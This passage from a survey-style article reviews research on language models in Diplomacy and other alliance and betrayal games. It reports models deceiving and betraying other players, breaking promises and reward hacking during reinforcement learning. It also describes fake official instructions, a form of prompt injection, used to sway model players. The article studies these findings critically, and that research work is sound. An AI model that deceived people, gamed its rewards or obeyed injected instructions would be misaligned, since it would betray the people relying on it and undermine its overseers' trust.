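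Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's popularity was lowering its score, because it might be reluctant to take centres from friendly players. They therefore ran the same test without messages. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages (p = 0.021), but by only 0.65 points with them (p = 0.79).

This fits their idea but doesn't establish it. Working backwards from the p-values, the difference between the two leads is about 2.5 points, with a standard error of nearly 3, so it could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, talking may have helped Kimi-K2 rather than hurt o3. But there is no sign in the results that o3 led Kimi-K2 because it negotiated better.

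Kimi-K2 also wrote more aggressively to weak opponents than to strong ones. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that it was modelling its opponents. But Kimi-K2 would also be in a worse position against strong opponents, and a player in a weak position has reason to be polite whether or not it has thought about its opponents.

### How much depends on the prompt

Early versions of the harness produced very passive play. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold more than half the time, which rarely wins anything. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times to make the model play more boldly.

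| Instructions | Share of orders that were holds |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% |
| Support your own attacks first and your allies' second | 45.8% |
| Take risks, because even a failed move ties down an enemy | 40.8% |
| Attack constantly, since units are "conquistadors, not castle guards" | 24.1% |

Playing as France, Devstral-Small captured nearly twice as many centres with the most aggressive instructions as it had before, and won nine games out of ten instead of three. The sample is small, but a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The model won more because the new instructions contained a better strategy, not because they included any information about its rivals' intentions.

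The researchers also looked for ways to reduce failed orders. Playing whole games to test every change would have been expensive, so they replayed a single turn between 30 and 120 times, which used about one eightieth of the text. Three changes helped:

1. They repeated the list of possible moves in a short summary.
2. They explained support orders and gave 12 examples. This mostly improved ordinary moves, and had little effect on the support orders themselves.
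3. They removed the record of earlier orders from the prompt that asked for new ones.

The third change is surprising, because the silent agents of 2019 to 2022 used recent orders as evidence of who was helping whom. The old orders seem to have been more of a distraction for Devstral-Small, influencing what it wrote next. But the test counted only successful orders, so it can't show whether the model became worse at judging its rivals.

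Prompts also affect how models rank. In further games as France, Every found that GPT-5 played weakly with plain instructions but became a strong contender with aggressive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with plain instructions, while o3 led overall. A model may therefore score low because it lacks a good plan, even if it could carry one out.

### Winning over an enemy

Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion separately. They set up a position in 1920 in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave Turkey one negotiation phase to change their minds. They told the model playing Turkey which persuasion method to use and ran 20 trials of each method. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. An attempt succeeded if a power raised its label for Turkey above "enemy".

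Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned arguments or appeals to empathy or fairness, which hardly worked. Lies still succeeded only 11% of the time. Messages containing a command disguised as an official instruction shifted the labels more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. Of the models that played Turkey, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1 mini had almost no success with ordinary methods.

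Reasoned arguments failed, but Mistral-Small may have been right to continue the attack, since six powers were about to divide up a weak neighbour. The success of apologies is more worrying for an AI player, because a power can apologise without giving anything up or changing the board. However, the experiment measured labels rather than orders, so a power could promote Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" and invade anyway. Other models may also be harder to persuade than Mistral-Small, the only one the researchers tested as a target.

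### Broken promises

To see whether models keep their promises, the researchers examined eight games for each of four models, with the model playing France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from France's messages and sorted them into four types. A second copy judged whether France's next orders kept them. The table shows how often each model broke each type of promise.

| Model playing France | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To join an attack | To give support |
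|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. In the human games that Kulkarni and colleagues studied, players failed to make the agreed move in about 24% of detected agreements. The methods differ too much for a close comparison, but both models broke their promises too often for allies to rely safely on their support.

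Duffy and colleagues call all the broken promises betrayals. They suggest that the models make promises they can easily keep and break the ones that would restrict them most. Incompetence could explain part of this pattern. France can keep a promise not to interfere by doing almost anything else, whereas a promise of support requires one exact order, and these models often got support orders wrong. The judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model's mistake could be counted as a betrayal even if it meant to help. Comparing each broken promise with the model's diary might help separate lies from mistakes.

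The judging is also uncertain. In a check on 50 messages, three versions of GPT-4o with different settings agreed 84% of the time. But versions of the same model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that their judgments were correct.

### How people and models negotiate

Models also differ from people in how they try to win others over. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) first studied about 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy. They used a small language model to label eight tactics in the messages, then measured how strongly each tactic was associated with the number of centres a player gained that game year.

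| Tactic | Correlation with centres gained |
|---|---|
| Discussing moves and plans | 0.24 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 |
| Apologising | 0.18 |
| Paying compliments | 0.15 |
| Reassuring the other player | 0.15 |
| Expressing opinions or feelings | 0.13 |

Every correlation is positive but weak, and the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in players' gains. The tactics may not have caused the gains, because players who write more tend to use more of every tactic, and a successful player may have more people to talk to. But eventual winners used more of the tactics than losers who had the same number of centres at the time, so a strong position is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

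Li and colleagues then took 1,000 negotiations from these games and asked three models to reply to the last message in each. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, negotiated most like the human players. A version of Llama that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek R1 was the least human-like. It differed most from people in how it discussed moves and shared information. Li and colleagues suggest that its focus on mathematics and code left it poorly prepared for social tasks. All three models fell short of people in reassuring others and expressing personal thoughts.

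Some of the gap could come from the way Li and colleagues measured it. They recorded whether a tactic appeared in a negotiation and divided by the number of sentences. A person who reassures the other player in a two-sentence negotiation scores 1/2 for reassurance, while a model that reassures just as well but writes six sentences scores 1/6. Long-winded models can therefore seem less reassuring than they are. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by also using a second measure that ignores differences in overall scale.

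Further training on messages from people who had just gained centres made all three models more human-like, especially in building rapport, paying compliments and apologising. But the models wrote only individual replies and never played a game, so the study doesn't show whether negotiating like successful human players would help a model win.

### The schemer and the peacemaker

The best-known results come from a series of public matches in 2025. Every's *AI Diplomacy* reports that 18 models took part, seven at a time, and that each could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. According to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy*, o3 (which the article calls ChatGPT 3) won most of the 15 games. Gemini 2.5 Pro won one, and DeepSeek R1 came close to winning more than once.

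Firstpost gives two examples of how o3 played. In one game, o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was preparing to "exploit German collapse". In another, it persuaded Claude to abandon an alliance with Gemini 2.5 Pro by raising the possibility of a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won.

The diary entry is stronger evidence of deliberate deception than anything in Cicero's transcripts, where readers had to guess what the program was planning. It also shows that o3 distinguished what Germany believed from what was true. But the success of these lies depended on the listener, and an experienced human player might have been much more suspicious of o3's offer.

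Claude models, by contrast, often chose peace over victory, according to Every. The project's launch post on Product Hunt says that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. Duffy and colleagues also found that most models came to label their rivals as enemies as they gained centres, but Claude Opus 4 did not.

In ordinary Diplomacy, it is hard to tell whether a peaceful model is being principled or just playing badly, because the rules reward conquest. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues had earlier changed the goal in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023). Players try to collect as many welfare points as possible, and each year they earn one for every centre they own beyond the number of units they keep. If France has five centres, it earns nothing with five units and three points with two units, although two may be too few to defend it. Everybody can do well by disarming if nobody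 attacks. Language models achieved high total welfare in this version, but they didn't protect themselves well enough, so a player willing to attack could exploit them.

### Newer models

Evidence about more recent models is patchy. *Diplomacy Arena* is an undated ranking of 15 models by CodeSOTA, a company that sells tests for AI. Gemini 3 Pro is first with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 57%. Nine models are within seven percentage points of one another. CodeSOTA doesn't explain what the percentages measure or who the models played against, so small differences mean little. All 15 models were also about a year old or more by December 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since they were released.

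Newer Claude models can deceive. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested several current models in a simpler game, in which agents choose between rooms. Some rooms contain food, one is deadly, and one agent has information that the others lack. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 behaved deceptively in every run in which they were the informed agent. Claude Opus 5 proposed the deadly room to another agent in 90% of its runs. Grok 4.6 more often stayed silent or endorsed a plan that would send another agent there.

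A model's behaviour was hard to predict from the company that made it. Rates of deception ranged from 59% to 100% among Claude models and from 6% to 90% among GPT models. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest rate. Patel (2026) found in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* that current models can also deceive as a team, using the hidden-role game Blood on the Clocktower as the test.

Claude Opus 4 reportedly refused to betray anyone in 2025, and its contrast with the newer models has at least two possible explanations. The newer models may be more willing to deceive, or *Four Bridges* may encourage deception more than Diplomacy does, since a Diplomacy player who lies may need the victim's help again in the next game year. Having Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 5 play the same Diplomacy positions, with the same prompts and opponents, would help to show which explanation is right.

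## What does training a language model on Diplomacy change?

The general models in the 2025 tests had never trained on Diplomacy, and they often gave invalid orders and broke promises. Three groups have tried to improve such models through practice. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model a memory of past games without changing the model. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to choose orders in games without messages. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a much larger model by rewarding it for its results in full-press games.

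| | Richelieu | DipLLM | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-4 | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters |
| What practice changes | The agent's memory | The model | The model |
| Source of practice | Games against copies of itself | Up to 500 games played by DipNet | 6,400 of its own games |
| Messages during practice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tests against Cicero | With and without messages | Without messages | None |

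### Richelieu's memory

Each turn, Richelieu prompts its language model to judge which rivals are dangerous, which would make good allies and what each one intends. The model then sets a short-term aim, such as weakening Russia. Richelieu searches its memory for turns with a similar position and aim, each scored by how well the aim worked out, and the model uses them to revise its plan.

Unlike Cicero, the model has a step for assessing deception when a message arrives. It checks whether the sender is lying by comparing the message with the intention it had already inferred, the sender's record of honesty and similar cases in memory. It also assesses whether to deceive the sender.

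Guan and colleagues filled the memory by having copies of Richelieu play all seven powers. They used no records of human games, but they gave Richelieu human advice, including tips on the balance of power and a suggestion to deceive others when useful.

In one game before this practice, Richelieu played France and refused a truce with Austria, and Russia won. In a similar position after practice, Richelieu offered Austria peace despite winning their war, promised help against England and arranged to swap Naples for Munich. It finished with the most centres. Guan and colleagues chose this example, so it doesn't show how often practice led to better diplomacy.

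In full-press games between the two programs, each Richelieu won an average of 6.8% of the time and each Cicero 6.1%. If Guan and colleagues played their usual 1,000 games with each line-up, that gap could be due to chance. But Richelieu won or led a draw 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.0% for Cicero, which is better evidence of a small advantage.

Guan and colleagues also added Richelieu's parts one at a time, in games where three Richelieus played four Ciceros. "Defeats" here include games that another power won outright.

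| Version | Wins | Defeats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Adding judgments of rivals' relationships and intentions | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| Adding short-term aims | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| Adding reasoning about messages | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Adding memory | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Adding self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

Short-term aims made the biggest difference. Judging rivals and reasoning about messages together added less than one percentage point to Richelieu's win rate but cut its defeats by 15 points, so they seem to have helped it survive. The aims also depend on the judgments of rivals, so those judgments may matter more than the table suggests.

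In a separate test, agents using GPT-4 identified other players' aims correctly 74.7% of the time. But all seven players were versions of Richelieu with the same instructions, so an agent could do well by predicting what it would do in a rival's place. That method might not work against people.

### One order at a time

Like DipNet, DipLLM chooses orders for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account, so it never has to compare thousands of combinations at once. Xu and colleagues contributed a method of training each choice so that the orders together still make a good overall plan.

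The plan they aim for comes from piKL, which gives each complete set of orders a weight that rises with its expected value and its probability under the anchor policy. The weight of one unit's order is the sum of the weights of all complete sets that contain both that order and the orders already chosen.

Suppose France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, and these are the only options:

| Paris | Marseilles | Weight |
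|---|---|---|
| Moves to Burgundy | Supports a move to Burgundy | 6 |
| Moves to Burgundy | Moves to Spain | 1 |
| Moves to Picardy | Supports a move to Burgundy | 0.5 |
| Moves to Picardy | Moves to Spain | 2.5 |

Sets in which Paris moves to Burgundy have a total weight of 7 out of 10, so DipLLM should choose that move 70% of the time. Marseilles should then support it with probability 6/7. Multiplying the two gives 60%, the supported attack's share in the full table. Real positions have too many combinations to sum, so Xu and colleagues estimated the totals from samples.

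DipNet played the practice games and served as the anchor. Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 3 to imitate the resulting orders, giving more weight to orders with higher values. Against six DipNets, the trained model scored 29.4% and the untrained model scored 9.9%. A trained version that chose all its orders at once scored 0.8%.

In a mixed group of agents, DipLLM scored 23.0%, Cicero 20.8% and DORA 5.7%. None of them could look ahead during these games, which weakened Cicero considerably. DipLLM still won more than one game in seven against six copies of Cicero that could look ahead. But no game included messages between players, so the comparison doesn't test Cicero's ability to negotiate.

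Xu and colleagues say DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much data as Cicero, but they estimated how much data Cicero needed from its use of computer chips. DipLLM also learned from DipNet, which had learned from a large collection of human games.

DipLLM doesn't separately predict its rivals' moves when it plays. piKL made those predictions while preparing the training data, and DipLLM learned which orders did well against the predicted moves. It may have learned something about how rivals behave, but these results don't show whether it did or only learned better tactics.

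Xu and colleagues also built an agent that used Richelieu's techniques through instructions alone. It played so badly that they left it out of the mixed group. Guan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that Richelieu outscored Cicero even in silent games. The poor result suggests that asking a model to reason about its rivals isn't enough by itself, but it isn't a direct test of Richelieu, because the two agents may have differed in their underlying model or in their practice.

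### Rewarding whole games

Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning in the harness that Duffy and colleagues had built. They ran games in groups of 16, all with the same starting conditions. If R is a game's total reward, its *advantage* is

A = R − the group's average reward.

Suppose a group has four games, with rewards of 3, 5, 6 and 10. The average is 6, so the advantages are −3, −1, 0 and 4. Training makes what the model wrote in the last game more likely and what it wrote in the first game less likely. It gives the same credit to everything the model wrote in a game, so a useless message in a successful game gets as much credit as the move that captured a centre.

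The rewards are listed below. The last comes from Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, which describes a model whose training matches Yan and colleagues' successful run.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining or losing a supply centre | +1.0 or −1.0 |
| Each centre above the starting three, in every phase | +0.2 |
| Sending a message in a movement phase | +0.02 |
| Sending a message in a retreat or build phase | −0.05 |
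| Giving a malformed command | −0.1 |
| Exceeding the limit on a game's total text | −0.5 |

The project cost about $30,000 and consisted of two runs of 3,200 games each, with games lasting only ten phases. One run improved, but the other stalled, mainly because its model never learned to use the command that ends a phase, a failure unrelated to judging other players.

According to Good Start Labs, the model always played France against six copies of Grok 4 Fast, which did not learn during training.

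| | First update | Last update |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 2.20 | 7.01 |
| Average number of centres | 3.93 | 4.87 |
| Turns the model took per game | 117 | 221 |

A "turn" is one step by the model, such as writing a message or checking the board. The reward more than tripled, rising by 4.8 points, but France gained only 0.94 centres. If France had held those extra centres for all ten phases, they would have added about 2.8 points (0.94 for the captures and 0.2 × 0.94 × 10 = 1.88 for holding them). Extra messages could account for much of the remaining 2 points, since 100 messages earn 2 points and the model took 104 more turns per game. Fewer penalties probably account for some of it too.

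Good Start Labs stopped this run after 25 of 240 planned updates and didn't test the model on separate games. Even the extra territory may partly reflect habits of Grok 4 Fast that other opponents don't share.

### The habit that spread

The model learned to send the same message repeatedly, collecting 0.02 points each time. This is *reward hacking*, in which a program earns rewards without doing what its designers wanted. The model also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no points.

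Yan and colleagues found that the two habits grew together and confirmed both with keyword searches. They suggest that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that bring no reward. The training method may have contributed, because it credits everything in a high-scoring game, including the diary entries. Either way, the number of messages a model sends is a poor measure of how well it negotiates.

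### Which other changes were real?

To find less obvious changes, Yan and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a neural network's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. They ran 900 games from the successful run through a separate model, Gemma 3, and looked for features that became more or less active as training progressed. A language model then grouped related features and described each group, for example as adopting the manner of an emperor. Other language models generated further descriptions from summaries of the games.

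Yan and colleagues tested each description by showing language models two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asking which came later. A description passed if it made the models' answers significantly more accurate. Of the 29 descriptions based on grouped features, 26 passed, compared with 3 of the 14 based on summaries. In a similar test, 32 people judged 18 descriptions. The table shows how much some of the descriptions raised accuracy, in percentage points.

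| Description | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Divides the map into "my area" and "your area" | +41.7 | +52 |
| Speaks like an emperor | +46.8 | +35 |
| Switches to foreign languages | +34.0 | −28 |
| Moves aggressively against Germany | +20.0 (not significant) | +41 |
| Proposes peace while planning an attack | +26.7 (not significant) | −23 |

The wording of the last two descriptions differed slightly between the tests. The human results are also rough because each description got only about 15 answers. Still, both tests support the findings about the imperial manner and the talk of separate areas.

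Neither test supports the claim that the model increasingly proposed pacts while planning to attack the same players. For the language models, the p-value was 0.653, so the apparent gain could easily be due to chance. People did worse with the description than without it. But the excerpts were only about 250 tokens (words or parts of words) long, which may be too short to show both the offer and the plan. A better test would compare the model's promises with its next orders, as Duffy and colleagues did with untrained models.

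Another description, that the model increasingly discussed other players' motives and incentives, comes closer to theory of mind. This description raised people's accuracy by 23 points. But in two of the three examples that Yan and colleagues give, France only tells Austria that their interests don't conflict. The model could learn to write such sentences without getting better at predicting what Austria will do.

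### Putting the findings in a prompt

Yan and colleagues also gave ten of the descriptions, with examples, to an untrained Qwen3 playing France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a p-value of 0.006 from ten games with the descriptions and ten without, but their figures give that p-value only with 20 games in each condition. With ten, it would be about 0.06, which is weaker evidence of an improvement.

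The prompt combined advice on alliances and rivals' motives with advice to threaten force, take risks and attack Germany. Duffy and colleagues had already found that aggressive instructions alone could greatly improve a model's results, so the gain doesn't show that the advice about other players helped.

Duffy reports in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* that Diplomacy training also improved Qwen3 by more than 10% on other games, including Hanabi and the word puzzle Wordle, and helped it on tests of customer support and industrial maintenance. Duffy runs Good Start Labs, which sells this kind of training. Hanabi requires players to consider what their partners know, but Wordle is played alone. Better general habits, such as keeping track of information, could therefore explain both gains.

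None of the rewards in Yan and colleagues' runs depended directly on understanding another player. The model could earn more by predicting England well, since that would help it take centres, but also through better tactics, fewer malformed commands or repeated messages. A more direct approach would be to reward the model for correctly predicting its rivals' orders before they are revealed.

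## What do other games of alliance show?

In Diplomacy, language models broke many of their promises, gave invalid orders and gained much of their strength from bolder tactics. The game's large map and complicated orders may cause some of these problems. Other games have simpler moves or test skills separately. In some of them, players choose their own partners and must eventually turn on them, while in others the rules assign the teams and only some players are told who is on which side.

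### So Long Sucker without talk

So Long Sucker, the chip-capturing game from 1950, has a single winner, so every alliance has to end before the game does. In *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, Sharan and Adak (2024) trained agents to play a version without negotiation or donated chips. They used three kinds of deep Q-network, a type of neural network that estimates the future reward from each possible move. All four players shared one network and learned from one another's games.

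These agents could still help each other by choosing who moved next or whose chip to discard after a capture, but the reward gave them little reason to. An illegal move cost 5 points. A legal move, if it was move number t of the game, earned

min(5, 83.3/t).

A legal move was therefore worth 5 points for the first 16 moves and about 1.4 points by move 60. The formula has no term for winning.

The agents averaged between 102 and 108 points over 10,000 practice games, while an agent that moved at random averaged −9. The agents' scores levelled off at 100 to 120 points after about 2,000 games. Under the scoring formula, a typical 61-move game would earn about 190 points if every move were legal, so the agents were probably still making several illegal moves per game. Sharan and Adak say that people usually learn the rules within a few rounds, but they didn't test the agents against people. The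 experiment shows how slowly this method learned the rules, but it provides almost no evidence about alliances.

### So Long Sucker with talk

An independent project put the conversation back in January 2026. Its first report, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, covers 162 games among four language models, which could send messages and also write private notes. A later report with the same main title, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, gives these win rates for games of different lengths:

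| Model | 3 chips each | 5 chips each | 7 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Gemini did much better in long games, where there is more time to make and break alliances. But its win rate in seven-chip games was 90% in the January report and 70% in the later one, which doesn't explain the change. The seven-chip percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests a small number of games.

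Gemini's best-known trick was the "alliance bank". Gemini offered to hold other players' chips, promised to return them once the board was clear, and later announced that the bank had closed. Both reports say that Gemini never technically lied, but it broke its promise to return the chips. Gemini also wrote privately that it should ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, while telling Yellow that they could both win. The project counted 107 cases in which private notes contradicted public messages. Such notes, like o3's diary in Diplomacy, are better evidence of deliberate deception than messages alone.

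GPT-OSS never wrote a private note in the optional notepad. A model can plan without writing notes, so this doesn't establish the reports' conclusion that GPT-OSS made promises with no internal idea of what was true.

When four copies of Gemini played 16 games against each other, they talked about taking turns fairly, using the word "rotation" 377 times, and never mentioned a bank. The reports infer that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. But copies of one model may find the same proposals reasonable, much as copies of DORA shared conventions that outsiders didn't know. The reports also cite the even win rates of about 25%, but four copies of one model will average 25% however they treat each other.

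### Against people

The project then opened the game to the public, with one person playing against three models. People won 535 of the 605 completed games, or 88.4%. The three models in each game shared the remaining 11.6%, so Gemini 3 Flash's win rate of 3.7% was about average for a model. Gemini had lost its earlier lead over the other models.

The models mostly fought each other. When they captured a pile, they discarded another model's chip 86% of the time and the person's chip 14% of the time. If they had chosen equally among their three opponents, they would have discarded the person's chip a third of the time. Some of this gap may reflect which chips were in the piles. Still, the models failed to combine against the person, who was usually winning, even though the person appears in 91.8% of their private notes. Diplomacy players routinely combine against a power that nears 18 centres.

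The later report has weak evidence for its explanation that Qwen3's win rate was relatively high, at 9.4%, because people ignored it. The report cites the chips that people discarded, of which only 3.9% were Qwen3's and 51.1% were Kimi K2's. But in the line-ups that it lists, Qwen3 held about 6% of the model seats and Kimi K2 about 55%, so people discarded each model's chips roughly in proportion to how often it played.

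The 88.4% may be too high, because only about one session in ten ended in a completed game. The project argues that people weren't quitting to avoid defeat, because they had already been eliminated in just 0.7% of the games they abandoned after playing at least one turn. However, a player can fall badly behind long before elimination. The opponents were mostly small or inexpensive models, so the result doesn't show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

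In 12 games, people tried to win by sending the models fake instructions, such as to forget their earlier orders and trust the red player. None of the models obeyed. Mistral-Small had been much easier to sway with fake official instructions in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy test.

### Betrayal with a jury

A player who betrays an ally in So Long Sucker has nothing more to fear once that ally is out. The Elimination Game changes this by letting the losers choose the winner. Its developer, lechmazur, in *Elimination Game Benchmark*, describes a contest among eight language models that works like a television survival show:

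1. Each player makes a short public statement.
2. Players rank the others as partners for private talks, then hold three rounds of private talks in pairs.
3. Everybody votes in secret, and the player with the most votes leaves.
4. When two players remain, the six who have left vote to decide which of them wins.

A player therefore has to betray allies without turning them into hostile jurors. In one message, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called a player its closest ally but said it had to end the alliance because that player would be too strong in the final rounds. In another, it cited the risk that the jury might prefer its partner. DeepSeek R1 tried to use a rival's betrayal against it by telling the jury that the rival had put opportunism ahead of loyalty.

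Some models couldn't keep track of the game well enough to be useful allies. They confused their own names with other players' or proposed voting out players who had already been eliminated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended an alliance because its partner kept making such mistakes. A competent player may reasonably avoid a confused ally even if it trusts that ally's intentions.

The published ranking covers models from early 2025. GPT-4.5 Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning were nearly tied at the top, with skill ratings of 6.68 and 6.66 and uncertainties of about 0.3. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage, since GPT-4.5 doesn't reason step by step before answering, and o1, which does, came ninth.

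The game's most dramatic messages are a poor guide to normal play. *A Game of Bots* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet keeping an alliance secret while creating a false public impression to influence another player's vote, but the article chose its examples by sampling messages and asking a language model to pick the three scariest. The benchmark's measure of how often each model betrays a private chat partner is more informative because it covers all the games.

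### A sacrifice in Blood on the Clocktower

In Blood on the Clocktower, players don't choose their side. The evil players know one another, while the good players know only their own roles. Each day, everybody votes on whom to execute, and each night the lead evil player, the Demon, kills somebody. Good wins by executing the Demon.

Patel had language models play 386 games, in which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. A lead of D points in the Elo system corresponds to an expected win rate of

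1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>),

so Astra should beat Opus 4.6 about 92% of the time.

In one game, Astra played the evil side against Claude Opus 5.5. Harper, the Demon, pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who gets information about evil players. Harper's evil teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power didn't require him to stay alive. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him, writing, "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."

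Harper made the accusation, and the good team executed Alex. The Undertaker, a good character who learns the roles of executed players, then announced that Alex had been evil. The good players concluded that Harper was a real Investigator. Harper became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

The plan relied on second-order theory of mind, because Alex had to anticipate what the good players believed about evil players' intentions. Good players assume that evil players want to protect their teammates, so they take a correct accusation as a sign of honesty. Alex also foresaw that the confirmation would be more convincing coming from the Undertaker, who had no reason to help Harper.

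Another trap required planning a day ahead. Claude Opus 5.5's evil team included a player who would secretly become the new Demon if the old one died. The good team had found the Demon, and this player joined them in calling for the Demon's execution. She added that if the game continued, they should next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. Executing a real Saint makes evil win immediately. The Saint agreed, expecting the Demon's death to end the game.

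Patel says the matches also reveal limits in models' long-range strategy and reasoning. Both plans look only a few steps ahead, and Patel chose them because they were impressive, so they don't show how well models usually plan over a whole game.

### What the Clocktower scores measure

A single rating does not show whether a model is better at lying or at catching liars. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary of Patel's results, attributes OpenAI's lead to playing on the good side. OpenAI's models were more sceptical of isolated evidence, but they and Anthropic's models were almost equally skilled on the evil side. Astra's rating is therefore not a straightforward measure of its ability to deceive.

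A separate May 2026 ranking by Clocktower Radio shows how far the two skills can diverge. Pairs of models play mirrored games, swapping sides. The Good side won 60% of the 1,560 games.

| Model | Win rate as good | Win rate as evil |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 83% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 37% |

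MiMo-V2.5-Pro ranked first overall because it was so strong on the good side, though DeepSeek V4 Pro was better on the evil side. DeepSeek V3.2 came close to the evil side's average of 40% but did very poorly on the good side.

Using copies of one model on each team also makes coordination easier. Alex could predict Harper's response to a suggestion by considering what it would do itself. Copies also tend to read a hint the same way, while different models might disagree about which plan was obvious. But copies can share weaknesses too, so an argument that fools one good player may fool all of them. Patel's ratings therefore don't show how well Astra would work with unfamiliar partners, as Diplomacy requires. A fairer test would mix models within each team.

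Being copies of the same model isn't enough to make AI players an effective team if they have no common goal. In So Long Sucker, people won 92.8% of 207 games against three copies of Kimi K2. Each copy was competing against the other two as well as the person.

### Finding the spoiler without reaching a deal

Outside parlour games, allies often want different things but still need to agree. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies this with TASMAN, a series of negotiations over public projects. Five parties, such as a company and a ministry, must settle five issues with four options each, which gives 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible deals. Each party has private preferences and a minimum score it should accept. A deal needs four of the five votes.

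One party is a spoiler that secretly wants the talks to fail. The other four can always find a deal that meets all their minimums, and they can pass it without the spoiler. The same parties play 20 games in a row, with up to 15 proposals in each. From one game to the next, each party keeps only a trust score for each of the others.

Sarker and colleagues tried three ways of calculating trust. In one, an agent reports how often another party behaved well or badly. If p is the total for good behaviour and n the total for bad, with older evidence counting for less, trust is

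(p + 1) / (p + n + 2).

An unknown party starts at 0.5. With three good observations and one bad one, trust rises to 4/6, or 0.67.

The agents were good at finding the spoiler. In games where the researchers had told two parties to bargain hard, agents trusted the spoiler least in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. But having these trust scores didn't significantly increase the number of agreements, and the agents needed advice on how to use them. The table gives results for Grok 4.1 Fast in games with one hard bargainer, calculated with the formula above.

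| What the honest agents received | Games ending in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores | 35.5% |
| The same trust scores, with advice on using them | 66.0% |
| A score of 0.5 for everybody, with the same advice | 49.0% |
| Random scores, with the same advice | 55.5% |

The third row shows that the scores already contained useful information that the agents had not used. Sarker and colleagues call the resulting loss the *trust–agreement gap*. Here it was at least 30.5 percentage points, the largest they measured.

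In one common mistake, an agent correctly predicted that the spoiler, a party it distrusted, would reject a deal, but wrongly concluded that the deal would fail whatever the agent itself did. A deal can survive one rejection. If the spoiler votes no, each honest party's vote becomes decisive, so an honest party should be especially careful not to waste its vote in that case.

Other agents trusted the proposer but held out for a better deal. The researchers had instructed the hard bargainers to demand more than their minimum, so holding out isn't always a failure of reasoning.

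The problem also varied by model. Advice made no clear difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was generally good at identifying the spoiler. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of games without trust scores and almost never accepted a deal below its minimum. Sarker and colleagues therefore focused on Grok and Gemini, which had more room to improve, so their main result doesn't apply to language models in general.

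### Groups that stay together

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, asked whether language models could sort themselves into groups that nobody wanted to leave. They call an arrangement *Nash-stable* if no agent would prefer to join another group or work alone. The majority game failed a different test, which let two players break away together. Nash stability considers only moves by a single agent, but that agent can join another group without the group's consent.

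In their model, a group's ability at each skill is that of its best member. If a is the average of these abilities and k is the number of members, the group's value is

a − 0.15k<sup>1.3</sup>,

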